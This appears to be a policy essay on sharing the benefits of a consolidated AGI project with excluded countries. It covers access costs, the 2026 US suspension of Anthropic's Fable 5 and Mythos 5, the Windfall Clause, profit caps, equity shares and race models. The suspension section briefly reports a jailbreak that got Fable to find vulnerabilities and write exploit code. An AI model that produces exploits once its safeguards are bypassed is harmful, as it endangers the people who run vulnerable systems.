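Most excluded states cannot distil a model, and many would struggle to use one even if the project gave it to them free. Running AI services takes computing hardware and a reliable internet connection, and the International Telecommunication Union estimated that 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2025. Where the electricity supply is unreliable, a clinic cannot depend on a model in a distant data centre. Dennis and colleagues cite research suggesting that high-income countries could gain more from AI, or gain sooner. Equal rights of access could therefore widen the gap between rich and poor countries.

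Recipients also need people who can adapt a general model to local languages, laws and ways of working. Rich countries train most of these specialists and attract many of the others. Only about one-fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India stayed there, according to 2022 figures quoted by Dennis and colleagues. They recommend combining training with good local jobs, since training alone may prepare people to emigrate. Microsoft and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, planned an innovation laboratory in Nairobi as part of a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) makes technology transfer and training one of three pillars of benefit sharing, alongside redistributing economic gains and controlling dangerous capabilities.

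Price is another barrier. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere. That is $240 a year, or 21% of average income in a country at the World Bank's upper limit for low-income status, which was then $1,145 per person. Dennis and colleagues wrote that no leading developer had introduced prices that varied with local incomes. OpenAI has since moved toward this with a cheaper plan, ChatGPT Go, which it launched in India in August 2025 for 399 rupees a month (less than $5) and extended worldwide in January 2026 at an American price of $8. At that price a year's subscription would take about 8% of the same income, though the plan has tighter limits than Plus.

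The price of basic access has fallen considerably since Dennis and colleagues made their comparison, but regular use of a frontier model may still cost more than a standard subscription. When Anthropic brought back Fable 5 in July 2026, it let subscribers spend up to half of their weekly allowance on the model for one week. After that they had to buy extra credits.

Lower prices for poorer countries are hard to sustain because customers in rich countries can disguise their location with a virtual private network, and some developers were losing money even at full price. Dennis and colleagues suggest subsidies instead, citing the alliance through which donors help poorer countries buy vaccines. They also warn that further price cuts may depend on competition between developers, which a consolidated project would end. A promise of cheap access would therefore need to specify a price or a formula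 for setting one.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government showed how suddenly hosted access can end. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, but it gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Foreign governments were eager to take part. *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (Rieger, 2026) reports that Anthropic had granted the Canadian government access to Mythos earlier that month, and *Cybersecurity* (Table.Media, 2026) reports that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was about to receive it.

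On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it didn't comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), carrying Bloomberg's report. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

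Lutnick gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, that it understood officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a method of getting round Fable's safeguards. Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the government later said a trusted partner had found one, and that CNN had learned the partner was Amazon. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code that exploited one of them.

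Anthropic complied but disputed the reasoning. It found in tests that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit. It said that applying this standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government has not published its own technical case. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong before and after the repair.

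#### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a regulation, as Lawfare explains. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, he relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the Export Administration Regulations, authorises a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

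Mayer Brown called the use of these powers novel. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreign national, whether from an ally or an adversary. It was also doubtful that answering a question over the internet counts as an export. BIS had said in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to let BIS regulate remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

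The government might reply that distillation makes access equivalent to handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that argument weak, because the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code as an export, even though an engineer with enough time can reconstruct much of the original from it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order, and the government withdrew the controls a week later. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order beforehand and did not need to.

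#### How allies reacted

*Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that many allied governments had already been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. They lost this defensive tool without warning, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) says the loss stunted their cyber capabilities. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the recall order baffling because the same administration had been loosening controls on the sale of advanced chips to China.

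The British government spent the weekend lobbying for an exemption from the US export controls on Anthropic. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reported that a source close to Trump had told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its release, but Britain evidently got no special treatment for this. The European Commission said that the controls should not be discriminatory, according to *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (The Star, 2026).

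At a summit in France from 15 to 17 June, G7 leaders discussed a scheme to let a limited number of "trusted partners" outside the United States use the most advanced American models, three diplomats told Reuters (*G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). President Macron also raised the matter directly with the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). The companies had no power to grant an exemption.

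#### How access came back

Lutnick first relaxed the order on 26 June, when he let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. He also let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it again. Anthropic described the approved organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone.

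On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing BIS's evaluation of the risk that they would reach the wrong users, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. That day, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about returning Mythos to its other partners, including foreign ones. On 1 July it restored Fable to users worldwide after 18 days offline and announced that access to both models was back, without mentioning those partners separately.

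At the same time, and possibly in return, Anthropic added the new classifier and promised Washington that it would give government evaluators earlier access to its most capable models, report serious jailbreaks quickly, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary security standard for the industry. The published terms contain nothing comparable for foreign governments, not even a promise of notice before another suspension.

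The episode is strong evidence that hosted access is inherently insecure for an excluded state, because the government of the developer's home country can end it within hours, for allies as well as rivals, whatever the developer wants. Local hosting would have made no legal difference, since the order depended on the user's nationality and covered transfers inside other countries. A government doesn't always need a formal order, either. Around the same time, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, and OpenAI agreed, while saying that this shouldn't become the long-term default.

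The episode is much weaker evidence about how the American government would treat a guarantee. It had promised foreign users nothing, so it broke no promise. A treaty might have obliged it to consult its partners or explain itself, and breaking one would have done it more political damage. Officials may also have regarded the order as a short emergency measure, which it turned out to be.

Foreign users were also better off in June than they would be under a consolidated project. They could switch to Opus 4.8 or another company's model, which might be inconvenient but rarely disastrous. Anthropic wanted its customers back and argued publicly for them, and because Americans had lost access too, the government was under pressure at home. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter against the order, according to Computer Weekly. Under a state-run project, foreign users would have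 no company with a commercial reason to argue for them, and if the project checked nationality properly, it could cut them off without affecting American voters.

### What the United States and China offer now

The main American offer is the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data centres, data systems, models, security measures and applications for foreign buyers. The government can support selected packages with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. Trump's stated aims were to extend American leadership in AI and to make other countries less dependent on technology from America's adversaries.

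This is ordinary export promotion. Buyers pay for what they receive and don't have to give up frontier training, but they get no assurance that the US government won't restrict the service later. Trump gave the programme to the Commerce Department, whose secretary signed the letter of 12 June, so a prospective buyer would have good reason to ask about future restrictions. Government finance for AI exports was also small before the programme began. From January 2020 to September 2023, the Export-Import Bank authorised nearly $8 million to help foreign buyers purchase American AI, a tiny fraction of the cost of one modern data centre.

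European governments were already trying to depend less on American suppliers before Lutnick's order. Earlier in June, the European Commission had proposed favouring European companies in the most sensitive public contracts for cloud computing and AI. The order strengthened the case, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*. In the House of Lords, the minister Baroness Lloyd said that Britain should build up technologies "that no one else can do without". Such technologies would give Britain bargaining power, and the policy suggests that at least one close ally no longer thinks goodwill is enough.

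China presents its offer as fairness to developing countries. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, announced in 2023, makes "shared benefits" one of three basic principles and includes help with AI infrastructure as well as access to Chinese products and services. The intergovernmental body that twenty-nine countries agreed to create in Shanghai gives Beijing another place to make such offers. None of this is a binding entitlement either.

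For many countries, the more useful Chinese contribution comes from companies. DeepSeek published the weights of R1 in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them, and Moonshot has published weights from its Kimi K2 series. A ministry that downloads such a model can keep using it even if Beijing later disapproves. Chinese models can also be close substitutes for some purposes. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 was among the models that reproduced Fable's results in Anthropic's tests, although the tests covered only a few fairly simple vulnerabilities. Recipients still need chips to run these models, and the developers could stop publishing new ones at any time.

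Free Chinese models also make it harder for an American-led project to use access as an incentive. A country that already has an adequate model loses less by forfeiting its good standing, so it has less reason to meet the project's conditions. If China joined the bargain and stopped training frontier models, those free models would gradually become obsolete, and countries that had relied on Chinese weights would depend on the project's hosted service for anything better.

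## Sharing the money

Money is a simpler benefit than access to a model. A finance ministry can count what arrives, and a country with an unreliable electricity supply can spend the money on power stations. The project can stop future payments, but it can't easily take back the ones it has made. But somebody has to work out how much the project has earned, and the people with the best information work for the project.

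There are four main ways to share the proceeds. A developer can pledge part of its profit above some threshold, or a project can give shares to outside countries. Outsiders can also buy shares as ordinary investors, and governments can tax AI and pay the money into an international fund.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes the best-known pledge, a binding contract in which AI companies agree to give away part of any "windfall". It defines a windfall as annual profit, before income tax, of at least about 1% of gross world product (everything the world produces in a year). Companies would sign long before they had a serious prospect of earning that much. They would sign with a "distributor", an organisation that would receive the money and spend it for the common good.

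In a shorter paper, also titled *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) suggested bands like those of an income tax, with each percentage applying only to the profit inside its band. Their example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they assume the world economy will produce $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Share of the profit in this band given away | Profit in this band in the example | Payment |
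|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Over 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

The company would keep just over 90% of its profit. With ten billion people in the world, the payment would be about $49 each.

Measuring profit against the world economy keeps inflation and ordinary growth from triggering the pledge. The 1% band makes a company start paying small sums before it reaches a windfall, which tests the arrangement and shows that the company means to honour it. The top rate stays well below 100% so that a company always gains by earning more. O'Keefe and his colleagues also wanted the rates low enough for signatories to compete with companies that hadn't signed. A consolidated project would have no such competitors, so it could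 afford to give away more.

American company directors must act in the company's interests, but courts give them wide discretion over donations and judge a decision by what the directors knew when they made it. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the pledge would pass this test because a windfall is so unlikely. They assume a 1% chance of the $5 trillion outcome and discount the payments at 10% a year, which gives an expected cost of $649 million today. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. (Discounting over the 41 years from 2019 to 2060 gives nearly $1 billion instead, which is still an ordinary sum for a very large company.) They compare the pledge to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which eventually made him more than $5.3 billion but were reasonable to grant when the company was small.

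This argument gets weaker as the windfall becomes more likely. A company that thought it had an even chance of earning trillions would be promising fifty times as much in expectation, and its shareholders would have better grounds to object. The argument also doesn't apply to a government project, which would need a treaty or a statute. O'Keefe and colleagues include nations in their definition of a developer but focus on private companies.

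The clause would give an excluded state no claim of its own, because the distributor would choose who benefits. The distributor would also have no reason to favor countries that had stopped frontier training, so the pledge wouldn't reward restraint unless someone added that requirement. (*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) covers the incentives of competing developers instead.) A suggested release for companies whose combined tax and pledge exceed a reasonable limit would protect them from paying twice, but the host government could then end the payments abroad by raising its own tax.

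### What a court could do about a broken pledge

In *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student examines what would happen in an English court if a developer refused to pay. The court would normally award damages, but only for losses that both sides could have expected when they signed, not for "remote speculation". If the developer broke the contract before earning the windfall, the distributor would have to persuade a judge that the developer had been about to capture more than 1% of the world's output, and most of the evidence would be in the developer's files.

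The developer could therefore save money by breaking its promise. Suppose that keeping the promise would cost $100 billion, and that breaking it would mean $1 billion in legal fees and a 50% chance of having to pay in full. Breaking it would cost $51 billion on average.

The developer could also sell its technology to a company that hadn't signed, just before the profits began. If the buyer acted in good faith, the court wouldn't undo the sale, and the distributor could only ask for damages.

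The student suggests several repairs, including a panel of experts to value the loss. Another points towards promising company shares instead of cash. English courts treat some shares as unique, and they are more willing to order a company to hand over something unique than to pay a sum of money. A promise of shares may therefore be easier to enforce, although the student is not yet a lawyer and recommends getting a barrister's opinion.

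### OpenAI's cap on profits

The nearest real counterpart to the Windfall Clause was OpenAI's "capped-profit" structure. OpenAI (2019) announced that investors and employees could earn returns only up to a cap, and that anything above it would go to the non-profit that controlled the company. It negotiated the caps separately with each investor. In the first round the cap was 100 times the investment, and OpenAI expected lower multiples later. A first-round investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If the stake became worth $5 billion, the other $4 billion would belong to the non-profit.

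OpenAI warned at the time that it might change these arrangements as the world changed. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, The Information and The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, but OpenAI had not acknowledged this. At that rate, the cap would double in about four years and be about six times as high after ten.

In May 2025 OpenAI decided to remove the cap. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the cap had made sense when it looked as if there might be "one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many strong AGI companies (OpenAI (2025)). He also said better access to capital would make mergers and acquisitions easier, according to Fortune (2025). Altman's first reason supports a cap on a consolidated project, since that project would be the one dominant effort.

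The change took effect in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company in ordinary shares, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The foundation will also get more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The early backer in the example above would now keep all $5 billion.

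It's hard to say whether the foundation lost by exchanging the cap for shares. A cap pays nothing until investors have made enormous returns, whereas shares give the foundation major resources before AGI arrives, as Taylor (2025) points out in *Built to benefit everyone*. But the cap would have paid much more in the extreme case, which is the one excluded states worry about most.

OpenAI spent nearly a year discussing its plans with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who secured several changes, including the non-profit's continued control. No foreign government had any right to be consulted. The foundation's first commitment is $25 billion for curing diseases and for technical work on making society resilient to AI. People abroad may well benefit from a new medicine, but the foundation owes other countries nothing, and their governments don't have to do anything to receive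 the medicine.

### Shares for countries in good standing

Forethought's draft treaty would reserve 10% of equity for countries in good standing. Half of this would be split equally among them, and the other half by population.

Suppose the project makes $1 trillion a year and pays all of it out. The United Nations has 193 members, including the project's nine founders. If the other 184 are all in good standing, they share the reserve. About 7.5 billion people live in those countries.

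- The equal half is $50 billion. Divided by 184, it gives each country about $272 million.
- The population half is also $50 billion. Divided by 7.5 billion people, it gives each country about $6.67 per inhabitant.

| Country | Population | From the equal half | From the population half | Total per year | Share of equity | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.46 billion | $272 million | $9.73 billion | $10.0 billion | 1.00% | $6.85 |
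| China | 1.4 billion | $272 million | $9.33 billion | $9.6 billion | 0.96% | $6.86 |
| Kenya | 58 million | $272 million | $387 million | $658 million | 0.07% | $11.35 |
| A country of 10,000 people | 10,000 | $272 million | $67,000 | $272 million | 0.03% | $27,200 |

China and India, with about 1.4 billion people each, would own about 1% of the project apiece. China would receive its share in return for stopping frontier training in a technology that its government considers strategic. India's $10 billion would be about 0.25% of its annual output, and Kenya's $658 million about 0.5%. The United States would own 52% and receive $520 billion, or roughly $1,500 per American, but it would have paid for its shares, while the countries in the table would get theirs free.

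The equal half is very generous to tiny countries. A citizen of the country of 10,000 would receive nearly 4,000 times as much as an Indian, and the payment would be several times the annual output of a country like Tuvalu. A government that small has almost no ability to train a rival model, so the project would pay the most per person to the countries whose restraint it needed least.

The draft doesn't specify what happens to the share of a country that loses its good standing. If the others divided it, China's exclusion would raise India's payment from $10.0 billion to about $12.2 billion a year. Recipients would then gain from one another's exclusion, which is awkward in a system meant to bring rivals in.

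These sums are still much larger than the Windfall Clause would produce at the same profit. If the world economy is about $120 trillion, $1 trillion of profit falls in the 1% band, and the clause would yield $8.8 billion for the whole world, less than India alone would get under the draft treaty. The clause would yield more than the 10% reserve only if profits passed about $2.3 trillion a year.

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, considers an argument that shares this small could be enough, because if AI made the world astronomically rich, even a heavily diluted stake would meet almost any material need. But he notes that some people care about their position relative to others, and that such a future may not seem real enough to reassure anyone now. A government worried about its military position has both reasons to find 1% inadequate.

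### Open purchase of shares

Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the risks of advanced AI, suggests letting outsiders buy shares instead. Under his Open Global Investment model, one or more companies would develop AGI under the host government's regulation, and people and governments around the world could own shares in them. He sees this as an improved version of the current system, in which foreigners can already buy shares in Alphabet, Meta and most of the main chip companies. He offers the model for comparison with other plans, without a high level of conviction.

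The model works whether there are many companies or only one. In the single-company version, the US government could suppress the chosen company's competitors by refusing them licences and restricting their access to chips. This would create a consolidated project in private hands.

Foreigners who bought shares would get part of the profits and some votes. Bostrom suggests that foreign governments, including rivals, might each be allowed to own up to a high limit, such as 20%. He also suggests classes of shares with one, ten or 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares, but the others might be restricted to citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI, and the 1,000-vote shares might go to founders. These numbers are only illustrations, but the choice of numbers would greatly affect foreign owners' voting power. If founders held 10% of the company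 in 1,000-vote shares and the other 90% carried one vote per share, a country that owned 20% of the company would have about 0.2% of the votes.

#### Protection against seizure

A government that hosted such a company would be tempted to take it over, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. Bostrom relies mainly on ordinary property law to protect against this. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes, and this covers foreign owners, who can sue in American courts. Congress can, however, override a treaty by passing a later law. Bostrom therefore thinks shares may be more secure than rights under an international agreement.

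He also relies on the self-interest of wealthy and influential Americans, who would own shares too and would lose money if the government undermined the company's property rights. Oil and mining companies do the same when they bring prominent local families into projects in unstable countries. The company could also keep some data centres and intellectual property abroad, out of reach of a single government.

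These protections are weakest for rivals. Bostrom acknowledges that the American government has frozen or seized foreign assets under emergency laws during national security crises, and that it can restrict foreigners' stakes and voting rights in sensitive companies. A Chinese state fund's shares would probably be safe until relations broke down, which is when China would most want the protection. Owning shares doesn't guarantee access to the product either. Under an order like the one that suspended Fable 5, a foreign shareholder could still collect dividends but would be forbidden to use the model.

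Bostrom accepts that share ownership is certainly not enough at present to make America's rivals give up their own AGI programmes. He argues that it might make them hurry less, and that they would prefer holding shares to being excluded from a national project.

#### Who can't afford to buy

The richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth, so open purchase would leave people in poor countries with very little. Bostrom concedes this but argues that nationalisation would be worse. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from zero, when everyone has the same, to one, when one person has everything. The coefficient is about 0.89 for global wealth, and he estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for shares. It would be about 0.96 for an AGI project owned equally by all Americans and by nobody else.

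The comparison is fair, but somebody who owns no shares gets nothing in either case. Bostrom suggests that governments, religious organisations and charities could buy shares for the poor, but this would be expensive. If investors valued the company at 20 times its yearly profit of $1 trillion, the stake that Kenya would receive free under Forethought's draft would cost about $13 billion, roughly a tenth of Kenya's annual output.

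A more basic problem is that buying shares at the market price doesn't compensate a country for holding back its own AI programme. The price already reflects the company's expected profits, so the country gains only if the company does better than the market expected. Early investors gain the most. According to a commenter on the paper's LessWrong edition, who had turned down an invitation to invest, Anthropic's first funding round valued it at $1 billion, and by 2025 it was planning one at $170 billion. The commenter objected that Bostrom's model would legitimise such gains for a small group. Someone replied that governments could still tax the largest gains more heavily, as long as the rates stayed well below confiscatory levels.

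### Taxes, levies and public funds

A tax could reach people who can't afford shares, but the revenue normally goes to the government that collects it. Bostrom notes that this is mainly the government of the country where the company is incorporated. At the current American federal rate of 21%, a company with $1 trillion of taxable profit would owe the American government $210 billion, more than twice what the draft treaty reserves for 184 other countries. That government could pass some of the money on as foreign aid, but would be free to stop.

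An international levy would turn that choice into an obligation. Countries that hosted AI companies would agree to collect a percentage from them and pay it into a common fund. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxation may be preferable to a private pledge overall, but persuading a few companies is easier than changing tax law, and most tax revenue stays in the country that collects it. An effective AI levy would need the United States to take part, and President Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation" makes that unlikely for now. *Democratising AI* (2023) warns that taxes may be inadequate if a few laboratories monopolise the windfall, and describes the Windfall Clause as a middle way.

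Another reason to pay people abroad, besides their governments' restraint, is that generative models learn from text and images that people in many countries have produced over centuries. *Democratising AI* treats profit sharing partly as compensation for that work. A levy fits this reasoning better than a payment for good behaviour, because people in a country that has broken the treaty may have contributed just as much to the training data.

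Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* proposes an entity that would hold assets on behalf of all humanity and pay a basic income, starting with the poorest people. If the draft treaty's $100 billion a year went first to the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty, each would get about $125 a year, compared with less than $7 for each Indian under the treaty's formula. Governments would find a trust that paid individuals directly less attractive, however, and they are the ones who would have to agree not to train rival models.

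Public wealth funds are another suggested way to spread the gains from AI. A government sets up a fund, buys shares with public or borrowed money, and uses the returns for its population. Bostrom thinks his model could make such funds easier to create, and cites proposals for governments to borrow to invest in AI. But a national fund would normally pay its own country's people, so an American fund would not benefit Kenyans unless Congress decided otherwise. Kenya could set up its own fund, but it would then be an investor risking its own money rather than a beneficiary of the project.

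### How profit can disappear

Most of these schemes pay outsiders a percentage of profit. Profit is what remains after a company subtracts its costs, and the company has a lot of control over what it counts as a cost and where it records its income.

Multinational companies can shift profits between countries through transfer pricing, the setting of prices that their subsidiaries charge one another. If a mine sells its ore cheaply to a sister company in a low-tax country, the profit is recorded there. In *The Global Allocation of Extractive Windfalls*, Chiocchetti and Moreau-Kastler (2025) found that multinational oil, gas and mining companies record a third of their profits in countries where they extract nothing. In a 2025 policy brief on the same research, they warn that the global minimum tax may not be enough to protect governments' revenue, and that special windfall taxes need strong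 safeguards against avoidance. They recommend the closest scrutiny when prices are rising. Profits from an AI model should be easier to move than profits from oil, because the model's intellectual property has no fixed location, while oil is extracted in a particular place.

Forethought's project could reduce the profit it shares without using a tax haven, because it would hire one or more companies to develop AGI. With $1.5 trillion in revenue and $500 billion in costs, it would make the $1 trillion profit in the example. If its American contractors charged $400 billion more for the same work, the profit would fall to $600 billion and India's payment from $10.0 billion to $6.0 billion. The extra $400 billion would stay in the United States, and the project would not have broken the treaty. The draft also lets members vote to transfer the project's intellectual property, and the right to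 commercialise it, to private companies, in which case the largest profits might never appear in the project's accounts.

Reinvestment can have the same effect without bad faith. The project would want to spend three to ten times as much on training as anyone else would, and the note mentions runs costing $1 trillion or $10 trillion. A single run could use up a year's profit, leaving nothing to distribute. An ordinary shareholder could sell some shares if reinvestment made them more valuable, but the draft doesn't say whether countries in good standing may sell theirs. They could wait years for a payout, and the arrangement is due to be replaced within five years of AGI.

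Some gains go to customers and never become profit. Suppose an AI medical consultation costs 90 cents to provide, sells for $1 and is worth $20 to the patient. The project earns 10 cents and the patient gains $19. If the project sold to everyone at that price, outsiders would do very well even without a dividend. If it offered the low price only to its members, their economies would receive almost all of the gains, and 10% of the profit would be worth very little.

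The power that members gain from the model is even harder to count, because an intelligence agency that uses it to break into foreign computers, or an army that uses it to plan operations, produces no revenue. Members could also let their armed forces use the model for free and record this as a cost, which would reduce the dividends of the countries most worried about those forces.

Negotiators could reduce these problems by taking a percentage of revenue, or by charging members the market price for their own use. They could also link payments to the size of members' economies, which would reflect cheaper goods and higher productivity as well as profits. The nine founders together produce roughly $50 trillion a year, so 0.2% of their output would provide the same $100 billion as the reserve. The founders would owe this even in years when the project lost money, which is probably why they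 would prefer to promise a share of profit.

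## Whether a guaranteed share makes racing or cheating less attractive

A government deciding whether to take such a share can compare what it expects from accepting with what it expects from racing. It gains by accepting if:

*promised share × chance of payment × prize* is greater than *chance of winning × prize − cost and danger of racing*

Suppose control of AGI is worth 100. The project promises an excluded state 5% of that, and the state's government thinks there is an 80% chance that the project will deliver, so accepting is worth 4. A state with a 2% chance of winning would expect only 2 from racing, even if racing were free and safe, so it should accept. A state with a 20% chance would expect 20 before subtracting the cost and danger of racing, so it should refuse unless it puts those above 16.

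The same calculation gives the smallest share that would satisfy each state. The table assumes that the cost and danger of racing total 1 for the weaker state and 6 for the stronger one.

| | State with a 2% chance | State with a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain from racing | 2 − 1 = 1 | 20 − 6 = 14 |
| Share needed if payment is certain | 1% | 14% |
| Share needed if payment has an 80% chance | 1.25% | 17.5% |
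| Share needed if payment has a 50% chance | 2% | 28% |

Forethought's draft treaty would give China about 1% of the project's equity. That might satisfy a state with almost no hope of winning, but it is far too little for a serious rival. Doubt about payment also raises the share needed to satisfy a strong rival much more than a weak one. If the chance of payment falls from 100% to 50%, the share needed rises by one percentage point for the weaker state and by 14 for the stronger.

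If racing would cost the weaker state more than 2, it wouldn't race even without a guaranteed share, so the project would be paying for restraint it already had. That cost should include the danger of a disaster only as far as the state's own racing adds to it, because a disaster in the project's laboratories would also hurt the states that had accepted a share.

### What the race models find

The simple comparison treats each state's chances as fixed, but they depend on what its rivals do. Formal models of races are meant to capture this with a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own.

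*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, its capability minus its care, wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the care the winner took, and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival, so at enmity 0 it doesn't mind who succeeds, and at enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

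The table applies the paper's formulas with maximum capability set to 1, so a careless team can beat a much more capable one.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

*Chance of disaster*

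A consolidated project would reduce the number of teams, which lowers the risk in every row of the table. A benefit-sharing guarantee would reduce enmity, because a state that receives part of the winner's gains is harmed less by losing the race. Halving enmity lowers the risk more with two teams than with five, so the two measures support each other.

The model's result about information is less encouraging for treaty designers. Teams in this model are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A leader that sees a close rival behind it takes less care, but it can't react this way if it doesn't know how close its rivals are. Inspections under a treaty would give governments this kind of knowledge. However, the paper's teams make a single choice and cannot sign a treaty, so the result is a warning about inspections while a race continues, not an argument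 against inspections that verify an agreement to stop.

#### Adding a pledge

Bova, Müller and Harack put a pledge into this model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. Their players are companies. The winner gives a fixed part of the prize to good causes, which every company values to some degree, so the losers mind losing less. The pledge multiplies enmity by

(1 − *pledge*) ÷ (1 − *pledge* × *donation enmity*)

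where donation enmity measures how much a company dislikes seeing the money go to those causes, on the same scale from 0 to 1.

If enmity is 0.5 and donation enmity is 0.2, a pledge of half the prize lowers enmity to about 0.28. When all capabilities are known, the leader's level of care equals its lead over the second company divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A leader ahead by 0.2 therefore chooses a care level of 0.4 without the pledge and 0.72 with it, which lowers the chance of disaster from 60% to 28%. The winner's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65, even though it gives away half the prize, because it is much more likely to have a prize. A pledge of 10% lowers the chance of disaster only to 56%.

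This is why a selfish company might sign. In the paper's main example, with two companies, both benefit from pledging the entire prize as long as donation enmity is no higher than about 0.4. They sign more readily when the race is more dangerous. A leader that learns it is ahead would like to weaken a strong pledge it made earlier, but it usually still prefers that pledge to none.

Some of the model's assumptions fit excluded states badly. It assumes that the pledge takes effect only when every competitor has signed, that the prize is divisible, and that the money goes to charity instead of to the losing side. Bova and colleagues leave cross-border pledges and competitors other than companies to future research. They also compare staying in the pledge with leaving it during the race, which doesn't settle whether a winner would pay afterwards.

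#### The "suicide region"

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two equally capable states deciding when to deploy AGI. The state that deploys first pays the cost of development. If the AGI is safe, the two states divide its value, though Tan expects the second state's share to be close to zero. If it is unsafe, both suffer the same catastrophe.

Each state compares deploying first with deploying second. Waiting does not protect a state from the other's mistake, so the expected catastrophe is the same either way and its size does not affect the decision. Tan calls the result a "suicide region", a range of values for AGI at which each state rushes to deploy even though it expects to lose by doing so.

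With *I* for the cost of development, *D* for the catastrophe's cost to each state, *π* for the chance that the AGI is safe and *S* for the second state's share, the two edges of the region are:

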